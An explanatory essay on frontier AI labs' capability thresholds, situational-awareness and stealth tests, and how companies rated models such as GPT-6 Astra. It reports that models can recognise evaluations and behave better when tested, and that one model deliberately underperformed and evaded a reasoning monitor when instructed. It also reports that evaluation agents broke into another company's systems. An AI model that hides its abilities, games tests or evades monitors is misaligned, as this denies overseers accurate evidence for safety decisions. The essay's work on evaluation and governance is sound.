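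Understanding still matters as a clue to how much a model can help. A model that can only recite known procedures adds little to what a library offers. But beginners make mistakes that no textbook describes, and a model can help with those only if it can work out what went wrong from unfamiliar symptoms. That ability is close to what a functional definition means by a grasp of chemistry, so evidence of it is a reason to expect that the model will also help with problems that weren't on the test.

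A model with a high exam score may still give beginners useless advice, and if the potemkin argument is right, low scores can mislead too. Models that misunderstand things in ways people don't may fail questions any competent chemist would get right, yet still be able to do the dangerous part. A low score on a human exam is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a person. A more direct way to measure the risk is to compare how far beginners get on a harmless substitute task with and without access to the model, using a separate group for each condition.

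### Three meanings of awareness

"Awareness" covers at least three things, which have different tests and matter to different rules. Situational awareness is a model's ability to use facts about itself and its circumstances. Test recognition, a special case of situational awareness that causes its own problems, is the ability to detect when someone is evaluating it. Consciousness means that the system has subjective experiences.

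Evidence of situational awareness can't be used as evidence of consciousness, or the reverse, although news reports about "self-aware" AI often treat them as the same. A phone that dims its screen when its battery is low has a trace of situational awareness, but people don't generally think of it as conscious. A person waking from an anaesthetic may be conscious without knowing where they are.

### How DeepMind tests situational awareness

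Google DeepMind's researchers care about situational awareness because of scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues a goal its developer doesn't share. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* (2025) treats two abilities as prerequisites for scheming. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use information about the setting in which the model operates, and stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. The researchers wrote eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth, and found no concerning level of either in the models of the time.

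They use the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. They argue that a model needs both abilities to scheme successfully and that this model fails the tests for them, so it very likely can't scheme successfully. Although the argument involves a concept that sounds psychological, it is based on capabilities, so it has the advantage that nobody needs to know the model's goals.

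It is strongest for models far below the threshold. A model that could recognise the tests and had a reason to hide its abilities might fail on purpose, which would require the abilities being tested. A poor score therefore becomes harder to interpret as models improve. Testers can look for signs of deliberate failure, such as a model that does worse than a weaker predecessor or improves suspiciously fast after a little more training.

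### The wording in Google's framework

Google DeepMind's policy has included a threshold of this kind since 2025, but the first version, from May 2024, did not. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, lists that version's domains as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. When the second version came out, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that the first had dealt mainly with misuse by people, and that the company was now addressing the risk of a system deliberately undermining human control.

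| Version | What the policy describes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | No level for situational awareness | – |
| 2.0, February 2025 | A "baseline instrumental reasoning ability" | An initial approach to detecting it |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 | "Illustrative" only: monitoring at Level 1, further research at Level 2 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | One Stealth and Situational Awareness level | Repeated risk assessments, and safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

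Instrumental reasoning is working out what steps would serve a goal. In version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches Level 1 when this ability gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". As a safeguard, the framework suggests an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model reaches Level 2 when Google can't detect or rule out the danger even with such monitoring, and the framework leaves safeguards for that level to "future work".

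Version 3.1 keeps the wording of Level 1 almost unchanged. A model must now be able to "discover" details of its setting instead of "work out" those details, which makes no obvious difference. The larger change is that the threshold is no longer illustrative, so reaching it has consequences. But Google made it a "tracked" level, a new category for risks of "significant but not severe" harm, whereas version 3.0 had discussed the same scenario as a risk of severe harm. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the response to a tracked level is meant to be proportionate to that lower harm. A model that reaches it doesn't need a safety case, which is required only for the higher, "critical" levels.

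Version 3.1 no longer includes Level 2. It places the most serious misalignment risks under the thresholds for automated AI research, and assessors are supposed to consider how well safeguards such as monitoring work. Google therefore still considers the possibility that monitoring fails, but no threshold now marks the point at which it does. The timing is awkward because monitoring got harder that year. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful to monitors than its predecessor's, and Anthropic found that one of its new models was much better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

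The threshold uses the phrase "cannot rule out", so uncertainty alone should be enough to trigger it. Another clause in version 3.1 weakens the threshold by letting Google accept the risk from a model that has reached it if Google judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it could do, and testers judge it mainly from behaviour.

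### When a model recognises the test

Any threshold that relies on test results depends on models behaving in tests as they would elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use by asking them to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

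A model's ability to recognise when it is being tested distorts tests of propensity the most. If a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of ordinary jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see the shortcut in only 2% of their trials (0.2 × 10%). The model would pass a company limit of 5% even though it exceeds that limit in ordinary jobs.

Recognizing a test of ability does little to distort the result unless the model also holds back, since a student who knows it's an exam usually tries harder. The clause about propensities in Google's policy is therefore weak, because it applies to models that Google already suspects of having enough situational awareness to be a problem, and it can excuse them based on evidence about their propensities, which situational awareness makes least reliable.

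Developers' reports on their 2026 models treat this as a present concern. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform on tests, could do so without its monitors noticing. This finding is about what the model can do on request, and OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks.

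More realistic tests help because tasks from real work should be harder for a model to recognise as tests than invented dilemmas. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation built from over 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious flags as its predecessor's. However, a model can still recognise a simulation, and some feared situations are too rare or too dangerous to copy from real life.

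### Consciousness by checklist

Conversation is a poor test of consciousness in a language model, because the model has learned from a vast amount of writing by conscious people and can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues therefore looked at AI systems' inner workings in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They derived 14 indicators of consciousness from what the leading scientific theories imply about how a conscious system processes information.

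Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory. In this theory, a brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The workspace has limited capacity, so information competes for entry. An assessor can look for each of these features in the design of an AI system. Other indicators concern a system's ability to monitor its own perceptions, its model of its own attention, and whether it learns to pursue goals through a body or something like one.

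The more indicators a system has, the more seriously the researchers think we should take the possibility that it is conscious, but they set no passing score. They judged that no system of 2023 was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators.

The method assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, which is a form of functionalism. Butlin, Long and colleagues call this a working hypothesis. Searle would reject it, and so would supporters of integrated information theory, which makes consciousness depend on a system's physical causal structure. The researchers left that theory out for this reason. For anyone who rejects the assumption, a system could have all 14 indicators without being conscious.

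Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has begun to produce evidence relevant to the list. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had found a "mental workspace" in Claude, which holds thoughts that don't appear in the model's output. How many of the four workspace indicators this meets depends on details such as whether the contents compete for limited space. The finding is about where information goes, not whether Claude has experiences.

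### Laws on personhood and sentience

No frontier safety policy discussed here makes a safeguard depend on consciousness, but several American states have legislated on the related question of legal personhood. Idaho excluded AI from personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also excludes bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects, which suggests that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of rivers as about AI.

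These laws don't depend on a theory of mind. A company is a legal person although it has no feelings, and so is a newborn baby, although it can't sign a contract. Legislatures grant legal personhood for practical reasons, so they can withhold it from AI without finding out anything about AI.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law. It would also prevent them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and would make people responsible for the harm their systems cause. These practical provisions would work without the word "nonsentient". A legislature can decide who pays for damage, but whether a system has experiences is a question of fact. The declaration would stay the same whatever researchers found, so no evidence of sentience could trigger protections for AI systems under it.

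### Welfare and danger

Consciousness matters for welfare, because a system that can suffer may have a claim on how people treat it, but it is a poor guide to danger. A chess program plays relentlessly for checkmate although, as far as anyone can tell, it wants nothing, and a system could attack a power station without feeling hostile. A system might also have experiences and be able to do very little harm. Legislators therefore have no reason to feel safer when AI is declared nonsentient, or more at risk when a chatbot claims to be conscious, because neither shows what the system can do.

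The two questions can still affect each other. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025) that ordinary safety measures, such as confining a system, watching it constantly and deceiving it in tests, would raise ethical problems if the system could be wronged. Some precautions avoid this conflict. In August 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case they are bad for the models, without weakening its safeguards against misuse. Separate rules for welfare and danger would make conflicts easier to see, because a company would have to say when it was accepting more of one risk to reduce the other.

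### What interpretability can show

Functional definitions need evidence about the roles that internal states play, and researchers can now supply some. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that an internal state representing Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The internal state for Texas played the role that the thought of Texas plays for a person who works out the answer in two steps.

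The same study found that the model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer was the method taught in school, carrying the one. The model's actual method also works for other sums, but a tester who relied on the explanation would have been wrong about what that method was.

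A newer technique describes a model's internal states in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first writes a description of a set of activations, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. A closer match indicates that the description captured more of the information in the activations. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the technique and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

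Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A description could be partly invented and still give the second copy enough to work with, so they checked their case studies by independent methods. Other tools are at an earlier stage. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved way to read which concepts a model is using partway through its work. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

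Researchers have become less hopeful about fully explaining how neural networks work. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of their mechanisms, but now prioritises work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

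Researchers can show that a model has a particular internal state by changing the state and watching the answer change, as they did with Texas. But without a complete account, failing to find a state doesn't show that the model lacks it. A threshold that triggers when investigators find evidence of hidden test recognition is therefore workable now, but clearing a model because they found none would be unsafe.

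The most practical use at present is to check other tests. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers found internal signals linked to the recognition of tests. When they suppressed these signals, the model misbehaved more often, so its good behaviour had depended partly on detecting that it was being tested. A company could require its testers to repeat important propensity tests with these signals suppressed, and to use the worse result when making a determination.

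## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

Most thresholds that companies act on concern what a model could do, so testers don't have to settle arguments about its inner workings. A model can meet such a threshold even if it refuses to answer. But applying the threshold still requires deciding what "could" means.

### Would it succeed if it tried?

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed a conditional analysis, on which having a capability means that a model would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. A model may not try in the sense that people do, so testers use prompts or extra training to direct it at the task.

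Defining ability as what someone would succeed in doing if they chose to is much older than AI, and so is the usual objection to it. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone being offered a bowl of red sweets when he had a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they looked like drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he can't choose to, so it seems wrong to say he is able to take one. Safety testers, though, want to count a model trained to refuse questions about viruses as able to answer them if it would succeed without the refusals, because an attacker may find a way to remove them.

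Deciding how much prompting and training to allow is harder, because training can create an ability as well as reveal one. Suppose a model scores 30% on a virology exam. If fifty examples of the answer format raise its score to 70%, it probably knew most of the material already. If the same improvement takes a month of training on laboratory manuals, the testers have taught it virology. Many cases fall between these two, and the word "tried" is too vague to classify them.

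A company can settle disputes over what counts as a capability by considering whom it wants to guard against. OpenAI aims to approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". By that standard, a model could have a capability if anyone can download and retrain it, but lack that capability if people can only chat with it. The danger does differ between the two cases, although this would be an odd way to talk about a person's abilities.

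Even the way a test scores refusals can change whether a model appears to reach a threshold. One of the biological tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 60 multiple-choice questions about know-how that people usually pick up only by working in a laboratory. A score of 80%, the experts' consensus result, suggests that a model may have reached the High threshold. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.3%, which is below that cut-off. It refused or only partly answered many of the others, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 54 questions, or 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which on this test would give about 38 out of 44, or 86%, also above the cut-off.

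OpenAI's adjusted figure is deliberately an upper bound, since Astra might have got some of the refused questions wrong. Testers can avoid this guesswork by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did for its harder biological tests. Such a version doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, it scored 0.35 while the ordinary model scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher figure.

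### Three companies' wording

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks, but the table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists none.

| Policy | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" |
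| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help when connected to equipment | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
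| Anthropic, novel weapons | Can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to new weapons | None |
| Google DeepMind, wording of September 2025 | Gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives enough extra help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

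Companies also differ in what they commit to do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI commits to the safeguards attached to each of its levels, whereas Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. If a model reaches the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to propose policies to governments. Its stricter recommendation for the industry calls for a strong argument that the model won't make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone, because it thinks the world could become less safe if careful companies paused while others went ahead.

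### Which user, which tools, compared with what?

To judge whether a model "could" help with a weapon, an assessor needs to know who is using the model, what tools they have, what they could have done without it, and how often they would succeed. The policies specify some of these details.

| Phrase | User | Tools | Baseline | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated |
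| OpenAI: "many hardened real-world critical systems" | None, since the model works alone | "Tool-augmented", with no list of tools | None | Not stated, and no number for "many" |
| Anthropic: "significantly help" | People with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: "functionally substitute" | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Not stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Not stated |

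The missing success rates leave the most room for disagreement. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 3%, and an expert team's chance from 20% to 30%. The novice got more significant help as measured by ratio, because the novice's chance tripled while the team's rose by half, but the team got more as measured by difference, with a gain of ten percentage points against two. The number of people who try also matters. With 100 novices the model would add two weapons on average, and with two expert teams it would add 0.2.

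OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline to decide whether a model has crossed its biological threshold, so rivals' later releases don't make the model look less dangerous. Those releases can still affect the next step, when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models in deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

Some of the missing values may exist but not be public. OpenAI uses three detailed scenarios for biological misuse at the High level, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It shares them with selected outsiders but doesn't publish them, because they could help someone plan an attack. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents most people from checking a determination against the assumptions behind it.

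### Anthropic's new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. The previous wording, from February, covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that it rewrote the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

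The new wording makes that threat model clearer. Anthropic now has in mind a team with money and scientific training but without a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. A model reaches the threshold if the team could use it to design and deploy a weapon without recruiting such a specialist. Under the old wording, a model might have qualified by saving the team months of reading, even if the team still couldn't have made the weapon without the specialist.

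The revision raised the ability a model needs to meet the threshold but lowered the harm required. A model must now be able to replace a specialist, which is more than helping a great deal, but the policy now counts weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. As a result, the threshold may no longer cover a model that speeds up an expert team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but it now covers one that replaces a specialist in making a weapon about as bad.

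The new test could trigger late if a model does most of a specialist's job and the team finds some other way to do the rest. Changes like this one are proposed by Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic records each change in a public log, so outsiders can at least see when a threshold has changed.

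### How Astra came to be rated Critical

Experts can test a model's dangerous cyber ability more directly than its biological ability, because they can let it attack real software in a laboratory and see whether it gets in. OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold to a model when it rated GPT-6 Astra.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal test results from the previous few days. It restricted the networks and tools available in high-risk work, strengthened the protection of model weights, and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new security standard. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and said it would work with government agencies and selected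 safety organisations to test the model.

Some delays that summer had causes other than the threshold. Agents running a cyber evaluation at OpenAI had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make its own systems more secure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, gives both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for the slower pace. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused then. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

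OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. It issued the Critical rating on 1 September with *Path to Astra* (2026). By then the company had the benchmark scores, including those on its new test of recent flaws, where Astra had also found and used two previously unknown flaws. It also had the results of two long experiments supervised by its own experts.

In those experiments, OpenAI gave Astra a goal, a target's source code, ordinary security tools, access to the web and up to 64 subagents. The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas. One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra could run its own code outside the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain malicious web pages. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded against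 the public version after another 12 hours. The other target was the core of an operating system, where Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

A tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failed attack on the browser. Irregular, an outside security company, saw fewer successes. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. The lack of public internet access in Irregular's tests may explain part of the difference, but its targets may also have been harder.

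Two broken targets may not count as "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's reading is defensible, because browsers and operating systems run on a huge number of machines, and Irregular found that Astra could also exploit unknown flaws in mobile phones and cloud databases. But a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have pointed to Irregular's results and to the word "many". The vague wording didn't delay the safeguards here because OpenAI read it cautiously.

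The rating required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI had been building them since August, so it could release Astra two days later, on 3 September. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for cyber help that attackers had disguised to get past its training, up from 59% for its predecessor. The company at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to open them to more people doing defensive work. It also extended its monitoring for unauthorised actions to customers' use of Astra with tools.

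### Who has to prove what

Most of the precautions therefore started with the weaker finding, that testers could not rule the ability out. Suppose that after a week of testing, a company's staff think there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If safeguards apply only once testers have demonstrated the ability, they do not start yet. If safeguards apply unless testers can rule the ability out, they start immediately, and anyone who wants to proceed without them has to provide evidence that the model lacks the ability.

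The probability of danger that a company can ignore depends on how bad each mistake would be. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 50 times as bad as protecting a harmless one, precautions are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Read literally, "cannot rule out" sets no such limit, since no test can reduce the probability to zero, so the phrase needs a number attached.

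Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that a model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more research. The framework doesn't list "cannot rule out" as a possible finding. But it also calls for extra safeguards during the development of models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level, so OpenAI had a basis for acting early.

The early start also affected a stricter rule. Under the framework, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements, and some training and testing of Astra continued. Development never stopped completely in those weeks, and by the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

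OpenAI uses the same reasoning for some of its alarms. If monitoring finds that a model has probably violated an important security boundary, OpenAI alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

Astra passed the indicative cut-off on three of four tests for High ability in biology. Two of those three tests may be too easy to tell recent models apart, but OpenAI took the cautious option and treated the model as High. Laboratory studies could still overturn that rating. For the Critical level, OpenAI relied on four newer tests, such as predicting which mutations will appear in viruses that infect bacteria. Astra fell short on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. However, OpenAI described most of the cut-offs as difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14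 experts.

A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the model can fail on purpose undetected. Astra's accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI instructed it to underperform. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by its predecessor. Astra did this only when instructed, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably.

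Anthropic also had trouble ruling out abilities. In February 2026, it wrote that showing a model was below its threshold for automated AI research took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". If companies can rarely rule out an ability, nearly every new model will trigger the same precautions, and the threshold will do little to distinguish one model from another. Companies might accept this for safeguards that take little effort, but they will be reluctant to accept it for a halt in development.

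### OpenAI's November document

OpenAI rated Astra under essentially the same threshold wording it had used in April 2025, without the update it had expected to make first. The only visible change was that its August and September announcements left out "tool-augmented". This made no practical difference because Astra had tools in the tests and OpenAI said its ability depended on "the right tools and access".

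In August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. At the end of September it was still working out how to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers sandboxing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release.

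None of the document's headings deals with the High or Critical thresholds, so the document appears to add to the framework rather than redefine what counts as dangerous. If so, the next determination will depend on how the words "many" and "hardened" are interpreted, as Astra's did.

### Do the thresholds avoid the dispute?

None of OpenAI's six thresholds or Anthropic's four contains the words "intelligence", "understanding", "awareness" or "AGI". Elsewhere in the two policies, these words are mostly used in ordinary ways. OpenAI mentions AGI in its mission statement. Anthropic mentions "threat intelligence", which is information about attackers, and both companies write about the public's awareness of AI. Google is the exception, because "awareness" helps define its level for stealth and situational awareness.

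OpenAI's safeguards do mention understanding. The company might argue that a model is safe to release because it "consistently understands and follows" instructions, even vague ones. A sceptic's objection that the model doesn't really understand anything would matter only if it gave testers a reason to expect failures with instructions unlike the ones they had tried. Otherwise, testers need to check only that the model does what people meant.

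The rival hypothesis, that disputes over intelligence do little harm because working thresholds avoid the word, is therefore mostly right about the wording of these policies. Many of the remaining disagreements are more ordinary. For example, OpenAI could settle what "many" means by choosing a number, which would not settle the meaning of "intelligence".

"Functionally substitute" is harder to test. Anthropic defines it by whether a team could manage without the specialist, so in principle nobody has to explain what expertise consists of. But testers can't responsibly let a team build a weapon to find out. They have to test parts of the specialist's work that are safe to test, and choosing those parts requires a view about what makes the specialist hard to replace. It could be knowledge, laboratory skill, or judgment about which of ten plausible designs deserves a month's work. People who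 disagree about whether a model understands biology will probably disagree about this too, and a model might do well on every part the testers choose but still be unable to do the job.

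## How Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was rewritten

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that does the work of AI researchers. The fear is that such systems would speed up AI progress so much that other dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, would arrive before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic has reworded this threshold five times since 2023. It announced on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market launch, that it had met the latest version.

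| Date | What meets the threshold | Anthropic's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model that can replicate and adapt on its own | – |
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development | Replication, at the level first chosen, didn't call for stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which abilities need which safeguards |
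| February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of progress into one | Part of a rewrite of the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Models that could replace all research staff, or a doubled pace of progress that AI plausibly helped cause | Readers found the February wording ambiguous |
| July 2026 | As in April, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much | Discussions had raised the case of steady or slowing progress |

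### From replication to research

A model capable of autonomous replication could keep itself running without people, for instance by earning money and using it to run more copies of itself. In 2023 Anthropic required stronger safeguards for models with this ability. In October 2024 it reduced this threshold to a checkpoint, which required only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic wrote in its change log that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

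The same update introduced a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic worried that AI could advance too suddenly for it to test for other dangers. It also thought that automating AI research might be an early sign that AI could automate other research. In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

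The checkpoint remained useful for ruling these levels out. It now covered a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and a model that couldn't do those surely couldn't replace a researcher. Once models could do these tasks, Anthropic had to ask directly whether they could replace a researcher.

### The survey about Opus 4.6

By early 2026 Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools.

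Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. The other five gave answers that suggested higher ability. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they "had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4.

Even within Anthropic, some people read the definition differently. It contains no philosophical terms, but colleagues can easily disagree about what an entry-level researcher does and whether a replacement has to do all of it.

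METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because all 16 people would have given the same answer whether they believed the chance was 1% or 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", for chances below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage. It also objected to the survey's framing, because a table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the result, although METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard.

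One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so METR considered it inaccurate for Anthropic to say that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In May, METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, in which it said it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

METR also doubted that staff can judge such things well. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

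METR also criticised the definition, because AI could dramatically accelerate research without fully automating it. AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only chose the direction, and progress could still become much faster. A threshold that required complete replacement would then trigger late.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on the absence of credible reports of automated research after months of public use. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. (Anthropic had the power to veto the review's publication but didn't remove anything from it.)

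Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 because it had become hard to rule out that the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. That threshold would have required a similar argument about misaligned goals, so Anthropic met some of its requirements without having to decide that the model had crossed it.

### Two years of progress in one

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new threshold no longer mentioned an entry-level researcher and instead covered a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This standard came from the older AI R&D-5 threshold, for which Anthropic had published the arithmetic in 2025.

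The arithmetic uses effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how well developers use it. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power grew by a factor of 4.2 each year, while better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 2.8 and improvements made after training by another 3. Multiplied together, these factors give about 35× a year, or 35² over two years, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000×.

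The 3 was an informal estimate. If the true figure was 2, the baseline would be about 24× a year and two years of progress would be about 550×, roughly half of Anthropic's figure.

### What has to double

Readers pointed out that the February version could refer to AI doubling the pace at which AI systems improve or doubling the productivity of the researchers who improve them. In April 2026 Anthropic said it meant the pace of improvement in "aggregate capabilities", or the abilities of AI systems taken together.

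Anthropic illustrated this with simpler numbers. Suppose computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9×. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81×.

Now suppose AI doubles only the rate of efficiency gains, so that efficiency improves 3² = 9× in a year while computing power still triples. The total is 3 × 9 = 27×, which equals a year and a half of normal progress (9^1.5 = 27) and is well short of 81×. To reach 81× with computing power still tripling, efficiency would have to improve 3³ = 27× in a year, or three times as fast as usual.

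AI could therefore double the rate at which researchers find efficiency improvements without meeting the threshold, because chips wouldn't arrive any faster. Doubling researchers' productivity might speed up progress even less, since they would still have to wait for the results of their experiments.

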